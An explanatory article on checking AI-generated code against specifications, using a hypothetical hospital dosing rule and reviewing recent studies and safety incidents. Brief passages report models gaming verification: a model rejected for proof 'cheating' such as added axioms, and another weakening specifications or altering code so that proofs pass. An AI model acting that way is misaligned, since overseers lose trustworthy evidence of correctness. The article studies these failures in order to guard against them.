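*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* notes that most of the evidence on specification-driven development comes from companies that sell tools for it. Several 2026 studies provide other evidence, but each covers only part of the pipeline.

In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a short statement of requirements reduces particular kinds of defect. Dhuri wrote 50 programming tasks typical of finance, healthcare and insurance, and gave each one to five models twice, once alone and once after a fixed 267-word statement. The requirements included exact arithmetic for money, time zones on all timestamps, and protection against carrying out the same request twice. In a hospital, this protection would stop the system from recording a dose twice when a slow network makes it resend the request.

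Dhuri registered the hypotheses and analysis before generating any code, and kept the first output in every case. Nine automatic checks tested for the types of defect the text was meant to prevent.

| Model | Defects without the text | Defects with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 |

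In 150 of the 250 pairs, the two versions had the same number of defects. In 95 of the other 100, the version with the text had fewer. Dhuri wrote both the text and the checks, so the results from Bandit, an existing security scanner, are stronger evidence. Bandit found 53 issues of medium or high severity in the versions without the text and 11 in the versions with it.

The result is convincing for these types of defect. It is weaker evidence about specifications in general, because the text was the same for every task and never described what a particular program should do. Dhuri didn't test whether the programs worked correctly, so a dose calculator could pass all nine checks and still wrongly reset at midnight. Sixteen outputs were cut short, 14 of them generated with the text. This could have hidden defects, but the improvement held for every model when Dhuri excluded the affected pairs.

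Longer instructions don't necessarily help. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that many software projects keep for coding agents. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from a standard benchmark and 138 tasks from less popular projects whose developers had written such files. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the model-written files increased costs by at least 20% on average, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

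The files did affect what the agents did. The agents used one particular tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they also ran more tests. Dhuri cites a similar result from *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), where the agents failed because they lacked programming skill, which extra project information couldn't supply.

Dhuri argues that typical instruction files describe how a team works, while the 267-word text stated what must be true of the code. This is plausible, but Gloaguen and colleagues counted completed tasks and Dhuri counted specific defects, so Dhuri's text might not have raised the number of completed tasks either.

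Another possibility is that writing a specification helps mainly by making the model think before it writes code. Garg tested this in a study described in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off*. On easy tasks, two strong models succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote code immediately, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they only reasoned about unusual cases first. Dhuri didn't make this comparison, so extra reasoning could also account for some of the improvement Dhuri found.

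On a harder task, how the model received the specification seemed to matter. Garg asked a weaker model to build a banking service that had to satisfy 20 conditions. The model met 23.8% of them when it wrote the code directly, and the same share when it wrote a specification and the code in one response. It met 45% when it wrote the specification first and then built the code from it in a fresh step. This is some support for separating the two stages, but each method had only four runs and the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18). The separate method also gave the model a second pass at the problem. A stronger model gained only about two percentage points from separating the stages.

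In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with ProgramBench, a set of 200 existing command-line programs. The model has to rebuild each program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not look inside. In their method, one agent experiments with the program and writes a specification, and a second agent writes the code in a fresh session.

With the added specification stage, the share of tests passed rose for all four models, by between 2.7 and 7.2 percentage points. GPT-5.5, the best of the four, went from 59.0% to 65.1%. The extra stage increased costs by 48% to 130%. Part of the benefit seems to come from having a lasting record. In one run without a specification, GPT-5.5 had the full list of a program's function groups early on but never mentioned six of them again and left them out of its code, which made 126 tests fail.

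Chen and colleagues also examined 50 failed tests to find out where the errors came from.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Correct specification, but the code didn't follow it | 52% |
| Specification too vague | 26% |
| Behaviour missing from the specification | 10% |
| Problem with the test environment | 8% |
| Wrong specification, which the code followed | 4% |

Most of these failures are conformance errors, which a good checker could catch. The low share of wrong specifications probably wouldn't carry over to clinical guidelines, because the first agent could run the original program to settle any doubt about its behavior, and nobody can run a guideline. The second agent also had the documentation and the original program, so the experiment doesn't show how a generator given only the specification would perform.

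All of these results are defect counts or success rates on tasks and tests. They don't show whether an auditor could judge the finished system more accurately. Garg came closest to testing this, by having five experienced reviewers look for errors in generated banking code. Each reviewed one service with an approved specification and another with only a description of its functions. They found about half of the known errors either way (52.5% with the specification and 51.8% without), but took 48 minutes on average with the specification and 27 without.

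With the specification, the reviewers linked 81% of their findings to a particular requirement. Without it they linked none, because they had no list of requirements to cite. These links help a team decide who should fix an error and whether to change the code or the specification. However, reviewers can link only the errors they find, and here they missed about half.

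## Checking that the code does what the specification says

Because reviewers miss so many errors, a team needs to check the code against the specification in ways that don't depend on people reading it. The team can use, from weakest to strongest, example tests, randomised property tests, solver checks over a range of inputs, and machine-checked proof.

### The 4-hour gap under four kinds of check

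The dose rule's specification allows a new dose only if at least 4 hours have passed since the previous dose began. Suppose the program counts time in whole minutes since admission, so it should require a gap of at least 240 minutes. Here are three ways it could go wrong:

- Rounding fault: the program rounds the gap to the nearest hour, so it allows a dose after 210 minutes.
- One-minute fault: the program allows a dose after 239 minutes.
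- Storage fault: the program stores the time of the last dose as a number that can't exceed 65,535 and then starts again from 0, which happens on day 46. It stores a dose given at minute 65,600 as minute 64. If a nurse requests another dose 100 minutes later, the program calculates a gap of 65,636 minutes and allows it.

| Method | What a pass means | Faults that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Example tests | The program gave the expected answers in the cases somebody chose | All three |
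| Randomised property tests | The program never broke the rule in the cases the computer drew | Most likely the one-minute and storage faults |
| Solver check over 30 days | No pair of times in the first 30 days makes the program break the rule | The storage fault |
| Machine-checked proof | The program can't break the rule at any time, after any number of doses | None |

The solver check and the proof also depend on the checker being correct and on the hospital running the same program the team checked.

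An example test pairs an input with its expected answer. Tests at 3, 4 and 5 hours would miss all three faults. A test at 239 minutes would expose the rounding and one-minute faults, which is why experienced testers try values on both sides of a limit.

A test case can also be a whole scenario. In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) ran model-written driving functions through dangerous traffic situations in a simulator and sent the results back to the model for repairs. If a model keeps repairing code until it passes a set of cases, passing them is weaker evidence that the code works in other situations, so a development team should also test it on cases the model never sees.

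In a property test, the tester writes the rule once ("if the program allows a dose, the gap is at least 240 minutes") and a computer checks it against many random inputs. If the computer draws 200 gaps between 0 and 1,440 minutes, it has about a 98.5% chance of drawing at least one of the 30 gaps that expose the rounding fault, but only about a 13% chance of drawing 239 minutes.

A solver check starts by translating the program into logic. The solver then searches for two times that satisfy this condition:

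```
0 ≤ last ≤ now ≤ 43,200  ∧  allows(last, now)  ∧  now − last < 240
```

If the solver proves that no such times exist, the program keeps the 4-hour gap throughout the first 30 days (43,200 minutes). With the one-minute fault, the solver could return a dose at minute 0 and another at minute 239. It would miss the storage fault, which appears only after day 45. A wider range would expose that fault, but somebody has to choose the range. The program should therefore reject stays longer than the range the solver checked.

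A proof can cover stays of any length. It usually relies on an invariant, a statement that remains true however long the program runs. Here, the invariant is that the stored time matches the time of the latest dose. The proof must show that this is true after the first dose and that every later dose keeps it true. With the storage fault, the proof fails because the stored time is wrong after minute 65,535.

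### LLM2Alloy: specifications from documentation and from code

Tests based on the code can repeat its mistakes. In *LLM2Alloy*, Rashid and Malik (2026) had GPT-4o write two specifications of a program, one from its documentation and one from its source code. Both were in Alloy, a language for stating rules about objects and the relations between them. GPT-4o then turned each specification into tests. Rashid and Malik treated differences between the two specifications as a warning that the code might not match its documentation.

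The approach was tried on two Python libraries. One of them, Flipper, lets companies switch software features on and off. According to its documentation, every switch has a unique name, but the code never checks for duplicates. The specification based on the documentation included unique names as a condition to check. One of the resulting tests created two switches with the same name, which should have caused an error but didn't. The test exposed the bug in all three runs.

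The specification based on the code stated as a fact that names are unique. Alloy assumes that facts hold, so GPT-4o wrote no test for uniqueness, even though the code didn't guarantee it.

GPT-4o also wrote 37 tests directly from the documentation, without a specification. They all passed and covered 68% of the branches in the code, but none used a duplicate name. Measuring coverage couldn't reveal the missing check because coverage only measures code that exists.

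With Cerberus, a library for checking data, the specification based on the code was more useful. It included the fact that both text and lists have a length, which led to two extra tests. All 34 Cerberus tests passed. A difference between two specifications is therefore only a reason to look more closely, since one may simply be more detailed.

This evidence is thin because it comes from one bug in two libraries and an old model. The number of tests also varied from 4 to 18 for the same Cerberus documentation. Still, the method would be easy to adapt to the dose program. A model that hasn't seen the approved specification could describe what the program does, and the team could compare that description with the specification. If the description includes an assumption that doses are always 4 hours apart, somebody should look for the code that enforces it.

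### An audit of 174 steel-rolling programs

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, combined several kinds of check. They used a language model, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write Python programs that control a simulated steel mill. Each time a slab passes through the rollers, the program chooses how much to thin it, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The audit has five layers:

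1. Static checks inspect the code without running it, looking for problems such as file access or possible division by zero.
2. Interval analysis calculates the range of values that each output can take.
3. A catalogue sets out 11 requirements.
4. The solver Z3 tries to prove requirements for all inputs within fixed ranges.
5. Tests on 200 random inputs and 7 hand-picked ones cover the requirements that Z3 can't handle.

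The table shows how many of the 174 programs had a proof for each requirement, and how many failed it in the tests.

| Requirement | Proved by Z3 | Failed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Never roll the slab thinner than the target | 174 | 0 |
| Never exceed the mill's limit for one pass | 174 | 0 |
| Never request a negative reduction | 174 | 0 |
| Make a larger reduction when the slab is thicker | 0 | 13 |
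| Wait longer when the steel's grains are smaller | 98 | 0 |
| Roll more slowly when the force is higher | 45 | 0 |
| Adjust the reduction to the thickness | 0 | 0 |
| Adjust the waiting time to temperature or grain size | 0 | 26 |
| Adjust the speed to force or temperature | 0 | 92 |
| Give the same output for the same input | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid sudden jumps after small changes in input | 0 | 2 |

Z3 also found two programs that broke the rule about force and speed. The proofs hold only for runs that finish without an error, so the tests have to catch crashes.

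Running the audit on so many programs also exposed faults in the audit tool. When the tool couldn't translate a line that changed a variable, it kept the variable's old value. For the best-scoring program, it therefore treated the thickness reduction as always 0. A constant reduction never shrinks as the slab gets thicker, so Z3 reported that the program met the fourth requirement. The program actually violates it, because the reduction is 2.0 mm for a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab.

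The tool had falsely reported this requirement as proved for 63 programs. After the repair, Z3 couldn't prove it for any of them, and the tests used instead still missed the violation in the best program. The tool had also reported the waiting-time rule as proved for all 174 programs after only comparing a fixed formula with itself.

Other faults caused false alarms. The simulator gives each program lists of allowed actions, called masks. The audit tool's masks were too short in some places and included forbidden actions in others, which made 22 correct programs look faulty.

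False proofs are harder to discover than false alarms because people investigate alarms but have no reason to question a proof. Siboni and colleagues conclude that "verification tools for generated code need tests of their own". One simple test is to give the checker programs with known faults. A checker that passes the dose program with the one-minute fault isn't ready for use.

The audit also did not require a program to finish its job. The best program stalled on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs, at least once because it kept requesting a reduction too small for the mill to carry out.

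### How often models can supply a proof

Success rates depend heavily on what the model has to write. *AxDafny* (2026) used programs that already had specifications, so the model only had to add the hints that Dafny's proof checker needs. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, asked for proofs about finished Rust programs. They used Lean and, for 50 problems, Verus, a proof tool for Rust. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, had a model write new statements about Rust programs and then tried to prove them.

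*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) required the model to write both code and proofs for whole software projects. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) started from descriptions in English, so the model had to write the specification as well.

| Source | Language or tool | Model | What the model wrote | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AxDafny* | Dafny | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proof hints | 725 of 782 programs |
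| Serbanuta and colleagues | Verus | Claude Opus 5.5 | Proofs | 49 of 50 problems |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Lean | Claude Opus 5.5 | Proofs | All 1,007 problems |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Lean | Claude Fable 5 | Proofs | 1,054 of 2,000 statements |
| Ye and colleagues | Lean | GPT-5.5 | Code and proofs | 27 of 43 projects |
| Vempaty and colleagues | Dafny, translated to Rust | Claude Opus 4.7 | Specifications, code and proofs | 535 of 6,870 attempts |

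When a short program already has a specification, current models can write nearly all the proofs. *VeriContest* (2026), which introduced the problems that Serbanuta and colleagues used, reported in May that the best model completed only 13.8% of the proofs. That model had a single attempt, while Opus 5.5 could read the checker's error messages and try again. Opus 5.5 solved 18 of the 50 Verus problems on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The Lean proofs took a median of 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20 each.

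The choice of language also seems to matter less than it did. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which the models tested together solved 82.2% of the Dafny problems, 44.3% of the Verus problems and 26.8% of the Lean problems.

Proofs are harder for new statements and larger projects. Ganguly and colleagues' system had proved or disproved every statement in an older set of 189, but only just over half of the new ones within 30 minutes each. Some of the others may be false, since a model wrote them. In Ye and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual requirements but completed only 27 projects, and even one unproved requirement can leave a bug undetected. The dose rule is much closer in size to the short programs, so a proof should be feasible.

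Lean has a practical advantage over Verus for auditors. Serbanuta and colleagues explain that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas a pass from Verus is a solver result that nobody can recheck outside Verus.

### What exactly has the checker proved?

A formal proof establishes a particular statement about the code, and that statement may be much weaker than the approved specification. This limitation applies to the advertising claim in AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* that GNAT Foundry, a tool that combines generated code with formal proof, "proves every line".

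Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny. On one set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which states what the result must satisfy. Dafny had checked that these programs were well formed and would finish, but not that they gave the right answers. A dose program that allows every request could pass in the same way.

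The earlier system's design wasn't at fault, because it relied on tests to check the answers, but it would be a mistake to read "verified" as "correct". Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline automatically rejects a program unless at least one postcondition refers to the separate specification. This check takes less than a hundredth of a second, but it doesn't establish whether the postcondition is strong enough.

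A model may also cheat instead of writing the required proof. Of the requirements that GPT-5.5 failed to complete in Ye and colleagues' test, the grader rejected 14% for cheating. The grader guards against tricks such as adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if the original statement is unchanged, byte for byte, and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

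The program can change during translation too. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten Python functions into WhyML, a language designed for proofs, and write their specifications. A solver then tried to prove that each translation met its specification. If the proof failed, the model read the errors and tried again, up to ten times.

Functions with simple conditions took 1.5 attempts on average, those with "for" loops took 4, and those with "while" loops took 5.5. The system never proved the sorting function bubble_sort. About half of the model's errors came from gaps in its knowledge, mostly of the WhyML tools and their libraries, and about 30% were syntax errors. Sonnet 4 is an old model, so a current one would probably need fewer attempts.

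The main weakness of this method is that a pass applies to the WhyML translation, not to the Python program, and a newer model wouldn't fix that. To get one function to pass, the model replaced its loop with a different method of calculation. In another, it changed decimal numbers to integers. Danial and Khan also found that the model switched to simpler specifications when it couldn't prove complex ones. If a Python dose program had the rounding fault but the translation compared exact minutes, the solver would accept the translation, and the Python program would still allow a dose after 210 minutes.

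Serbanuta and colleagues reduce this risk by using conventional software to translate the Rust code. They also ran the Rust and Lean versions of 105 programs on a total of 19,555 test cases, and the results always matched.

### Where formally verified systems still had bugs

Even a sound proof that code meets the right specification covers only part of a working system. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that coordinate several computers, even though the systems' developers had proved key parts correct.

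| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a message arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification didn't rule out carrying out a request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

The protocols, which are the rules the computers use to reach agreement, are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in them, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. The systems were research prototypes, so the proportions may differ in commercial software.

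If the code that fetches a patient's dose records loses the latest record when the network fails, the verified program will measure the 4-hour gap from an earlier dose and may allow the next dose too soon. The team has to test this code separately. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that, among other tests, duplicates and reorders network messages and simulates disk errors. It detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

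### Behaviour that the specification doesn't mention

IronFleet, one of the systems Fonseca and colleagues studied, carried out each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they already knew that the specification didn't include this guarantee. A later change could therefore have removed this useful feature and still passed verification.

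Unrequested behaviour can also be harmful. A generated dose program might enforce the 4-hour gap but also send patients' names to an outside server. If the specification covers only which doses to allow, the program could pass all four kinds of check.

Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit looks for extra behaviour by disabling parts of the code and rerunning verification. If the program still passes, the specification may not require the disabled part. Someone must then decide whether to add a requirement or delete the code.

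Hidden behaviour that changes the program's answers is easier to catch. If the program allowed any dose requested by a user named "admin", a proof covering every user would fail, although ordinary tests would probably pass.

For other unwanted behaviour, the best protection is to limit what the program can do. Siboni and colleagues let their steel-rolling programs use only two mathematical libraries, and their static checks look for forbidden imports, file access and commands that run text as code. A dose program only has to read one patient's record and return an answer, so the hospital can run it without a network connection, permission to change files, or access to other patients' records. The operating system should enforce these limits, because a static check may miss a forbidden operation that is disguised in the code.

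The program also needs limits on time and memory. In one experiment in *AxDafny*, Dafny accepted solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming tasks, but only 6 of those solutions passed the original tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. A time limit can stop a slow program, but the hospital must also decide what happens to the nurse's request when the program is stopped.

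Permissions don't prevent misuse of access that the program needs. A program that records new doses must be able to write to the patient's record, so it could also alter an old dose. The specification should list what the program may change and require it to leave everything else alone, so that the checker can test the code against that rule.

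## When the specification itself is wrong

Proofs, solver checks and most tests compare code with its specification, so they can't show that the specification is wrong. To find that kind of error, a team has to compare the specification with what people wanted and with how the world works. In 1997, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson described how the three fit together in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. They separate these statements:

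- The requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the world. For the dose rule, no patient takes more than 4 g of the drug in any 24 hours.
- The specification, S, is what the software must do, described only in terms of things it can detect or control. The software must refuse a request if the recorded doses and the new one would add up to more than 4 g in 24 hours.
- The domain assumptions, D, are facts about the world that don't depend on the software. Staff record every dose at the right time, and nurses don't give doses that the software has refused.

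The specification does its job if the requirement follows from it and the domain assumptions:

```
D, S ⊢ R
```

The symbol ⊢ means that anyone who accepts the statements on the left can deduce the one on the right without knowing anything more about the world.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift with a sensor that switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor. The car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so software that stops the motor when the sensor switches on leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn parts let the car rise 12 inches instead, it stops nearly 4 inches too high, even though the software still meets its specification.

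The relation can fail in four ways.

| What is wrong | Example | Does R follow from D and S? |
|---|---|---|
| S misstates R | The limit applies to each calendar day | No |
| S omits a case | The limit covers scheduled doses but not extra doses that a patient asks for | No |
| D is false | A patient took 2 g at home and nobody recorded it | Yes, but D isn't true |
| R isn't what people needed | 4 g is too much for a patient who weighs 40 kg | Yes, and D is true, but the patient still comes to harm |

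If somebody writes R as a separate formula, a solver can detect that S misstates R or omits a case. But if the same model writes both formulas and misreads "24 hours" the same way each time, R will follow from S and the solver will find no error. No solver can detect a false assumption or a badly chosen requirement, because the logic is sound in both cases, so finding them takes evidence about the hospital and its patients.

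Jackson adds that a specification lets programmers work without knowing the environment or the customer's requirement, so a generator doesn't need to see the guideline.

### Six grams in 20 hours

Suppose the extraction turned "24 hours" into "calendar day" and the pharmacist approved it. A patient then takes 1 g every 4 hours, starting at 11:00.

| Time of dose | Total since midnight | Total in the past 24 hours |
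|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 1 g | 1 g |
| 15:00 | 2 g | 2 g |
| 19:00 | 3 g | 3 g |
| 23:00 | 4 g | 4 g |
| 03:00 | 1 g | 5 g |
| 07:00 | 2 g | 6 g |

The software allows all six doses because they obey the specification, and the patient receives 6 g in 20 hours. This is the worst the error can get, because the 4-hour gap allows at most six doses in 24 hours.

A tester working from the specification would check whether the software refuses a fifth dose on the same day. In the test, a patient has taken 1 g at 01:00, 05:00, 09:00 and 13:00 and asks for another at 17:00. The software refuses, and the test passes. The test is well designed because the doses are far enough apart that only the daily limit can explain the refusal.

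The program keeps a total, sets it to zero at midnight and refuses any request that would take the total above 4 g. A proof checker can also confirm that this satisfies the calendar-day formula for every possible history. Randomised tests also pass if the computer works out the expected answers from the same formula.

If a specification limits a drug to "no more than 4 g per calendar day" when it should say "no more than 4 g in 24 hours", the people who could catch the error may miss it. A programmer reviewing the code finds a total that resets at midnight, as the specification requires. The pharmacist has already seen the two phrases side by side, but many people use them interchangeably. At 07:00, a nurse may be falsely reassured by a screen that reads "1 g of 4 g given today", because that total leaves out doses given before midnight.

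The test that exposes the error uses the doses in the table. After doses at 11:00, 15:00, 19:00 and 23:00, the software must refuse a request at 03:00. It allows the dose, so the test fails.

The expected answer has to come from someone working from the guideline or from knowledge of the drug. If a tester gives a model the approved specification and asks what the software should do at 03:00, the model will answer "allow", and the test will confirm the error instead of catching it.

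### Common-cause error

A common-cause error is one mistake that makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. If a proof, a set of tests and a code review all use the calendar-day specification as their standard, all three will miss the dosing error, and so would a fourth check based on the same specification.

People can also make the same mistake without sharing a faulty document. The best-known evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which several programmers each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. The method relies on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities.

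Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 cases with more than one failure.

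About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Programs from both universities failed on the same cases, and in a questionnaire the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

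The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming argued that better development practices would make shared faults less likely. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

The students also had a good specification. An earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities, and Knight and Leveson didn't attribute any of the shared faults to it. If it had contained a clear but wrong rule, all 27 programs would probably have followed it, and so would the 28th program, whose outputs were used as the correct answers. The experiment would then not have recorded the error as a failure.

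Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with them again. Several programs from one model may well share more faults than the students' programs did. The other versions could outvote one with an unusual coding mistake, but all of them would reset the dose count at midnight if the specification required it.

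### How much a second extraction helps

Comparing two extractions of the guideline also tells a team less the more often both extractions make the same mistake.

Suppose each extraction gets 10 of the 200 clauses (5%) wrong in the earlier hypothetical specification. If errors were independent, the second extraction would also get about 5% of those 10 wrong, so at most about half a wrong clause, on average, would pass the comparison. If the two extractions share half of their errors, 5 wrong clauses pass.

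| Share of the first extraction's errors that the second repeats | Differences found | Wrong clauses that pass | Error rate among matching clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 25% | 15 | 2.5 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 2.6% |
| 90% | 2 | 9 | 4.5% |

If the extractions share half of their errors, comparing them only cuts the error rate among matching clauses from 5% to 2.6%. If they share 90%, the team finds only two differences and may wrongly conclude that the specification is nearly perfect.

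Which row of the table applies depends on the source. A random slip, such as a missing digit, is unlikely to happen twice in the same place. But if a phrase is ambiguous, both extractions may use its more common meaning. The team most needs help where the guideline is unclear, and a second extraction is therefore least useful there.

Extracting the second version from a different document, such as the drug's official product information, should reduce shared errors. Some of the differences between the versions will then be real disagreements between the documents, and a pharmacist has to decide which to follow.

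### Errors in spacecraft, a runway accident and a proof

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, traced the causes of 209 errors in software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. All of them could have had significant or catastrophic effects, and engineers did not find them until integration and system testing.

When the software did the wrong thing, it was mainly because developers hadn't recognised or understood a requirement. A missing requirement played a part in nearly half of these safety-related errors. Errors without safety implications came more often from the design phase. Wrong values in conditions or limits were particularly dangerous, and 73% of them were safety-related. A limit that resets at the wrong time is a similar kind of error.

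Engineers did find these errors before launch, which suggests that testing a whole system can reveal faults in its requirements. The study can't show how many faults the tests missed.

In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop examined 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace. Missing code caused 40% of them, often because nobody had anticipated the situation. Only 16% were traditional programming errors, and none came from a compiler or programming language. These classifications were subjective and made in hindsight. Even so, they support Prokop's advice to start backup software from different requirements and test it separately, which matters more than using a different programming language.

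A false domain assumption can contribute to a fatal accident. In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people. According to the official accident report, in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996), the aircraft was serviceable and its automatic systems activated only when their programmed conditions were met.

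The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, could extend only if both main landing gear legs were compressed or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers could operate only if both legs were compressed. These conditions were meant to prevent the braking devices from operating in flight.

The pilots had tilted the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right leg touched the runway first. The left leg touched down 9 seconds and 755 m later, with 1,275 m of runway remaining. The spoilers and reversers couldn't operate until then, and the crew had no way to override the conditions. The aircraft was still moving at 72 knots when it reached the end of the runway.

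In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the braking devices be available once the aircraft had landed. The specification met that requirement only if an aircraft compresses both landing gear legs or spins both sets of wheels soon after landing, and this aircraft did neither during those 9 seconds.

The false assumption may also have been about the wheels. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* suggests the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway, which isn't true when tyres slide on a layer of water. The accident report includes evidence of such sliding, but the sliding was most severe near the end of the runway, so the late contact of the left leg better explains the 9-second delay.

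The specification was only one of several causes. The report gave the crew's decisions as the main cause and listed the aircraft's design and its operating manual as contributing factors. The tailwind was well above the permitted limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing.

A different problem arose in November 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion among Lean users, Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue (2025) asked whether the formal statement matched what the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked. Buzzard suspected a problem with the formal statement.

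Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, replied that the statement did match a question Erdős had asked. Erdős and three colleagues had posed a harder version in a 1996 paper. In two collections the following year, Erdős left out a condition, which made the problem easy. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version but written it down wrongly.

The AI correctly proved a Lean statement that was faithful to its source, but the source may have contained a mistake. A pipeline that faithfully copies a misprint from a guideline would have the same problem. Here, Bloom recognised the problem because he knew the other version and because the proof was surprisingly short.

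Formal statements can also be wrong when the source is right. Google DeepMind warns that a statement in *Formal Conjectures*, its library of unsolved problems written in Lean, may not capture every nuance of the original. It relies on careful human review and plans to use AlphaProof, an AI system that proves theorems, to help find mistakes. Most of the statements in Epoch AI's test of AI models came from this library, and software wrote the rest. Bloom checked that each new statement was faithful to the original, while a proof checker assessed the models' answers.

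### Starting from the harm

Hazard analysis starts with a harm and works backwards to find how it could happen. Because it doesn't begin with the specification, it may reveal errors that conformance checks miss. In one version, obstacle analysis, a team takes a statement it relies on and looks for conditions that would make it false.

Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up. The designers assume that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But the air conditioning can also make the engine speed up, so on a hot day the brake might release when the driver doesn't want to move.

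For the dose rule, the team would ask how a patient could receive more than 4 g in 24 hours even though the software had checked every request. The software may count doses before and after midnight separately. The patient may have taken the drug at home, or a nurse may have entered a dose several hours late. Another medicine may contain the same drug under a different name. These answers include both errors in the specification and false assumptions about the domain.

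A solver can calculate the largest amount that the specification allows in any 24 hours, which is 6 g for the calendar-day version. The pharmacist can spot the mistake from that number without reading a formula.

This works because the analysis starts from what the drug does in the body, where its effects can continue past midnight. If the team starts instead from "too much in one day", or asks a model to list hazards after reading the specification, the analysis may repeat the original mistake. No hazard analysis is certain to be complete. Prokop judged that in 16% of the aerospace incidents, nobody could have foreseen the problem with reasonable effort.

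### Scenarios written before the specification

The team can also have a pharmacist who hasn't seen the specification, and so can't copy its errors, write a set of dosing histories and decide what should happen in each. The team keeps these sealed until the software is ready.

Whether a scenario exposes the calendar-day error depends on when it starts. Suppose a patient takes 1 g every 4 hours, and the pharmacist expects the software to refuse the fifth dose. If the first dose is at 07:00, the fifth is at 23:00 and the software correctly refuses it. If the first dose is at 08:00 or later, the fifth falls on the next day and the software wrongly allows it.

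A starting hour chosen at random would therefore expose the error in 16 cases out of 24. In practice the chance may be lower, because a neat example often starts early in the morning and ends the same evening. The team can raise the chance by asking for some scenarios that run overnight, past the end of a month or through a clock change. Asking for these doesn't reveal how the specification treats them.

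The same kind of planning could help in aviation. Prokop cites the F-22 fighter's first deployment in 2007, when crossing the international date line caused a software problem, and asks whether the requirements should have covered the date line or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the error.

Scenarios are less useful for errors that appear only in unusual circumstances. Each program in Knight and Leveson's experiment had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The cosine fault caused at most 206 failures in a million cases in any one program, so 200 random tests had only about a 4% chance of finding it. An expert who chooses difficult cases should do better, but only for difficulties they think of.

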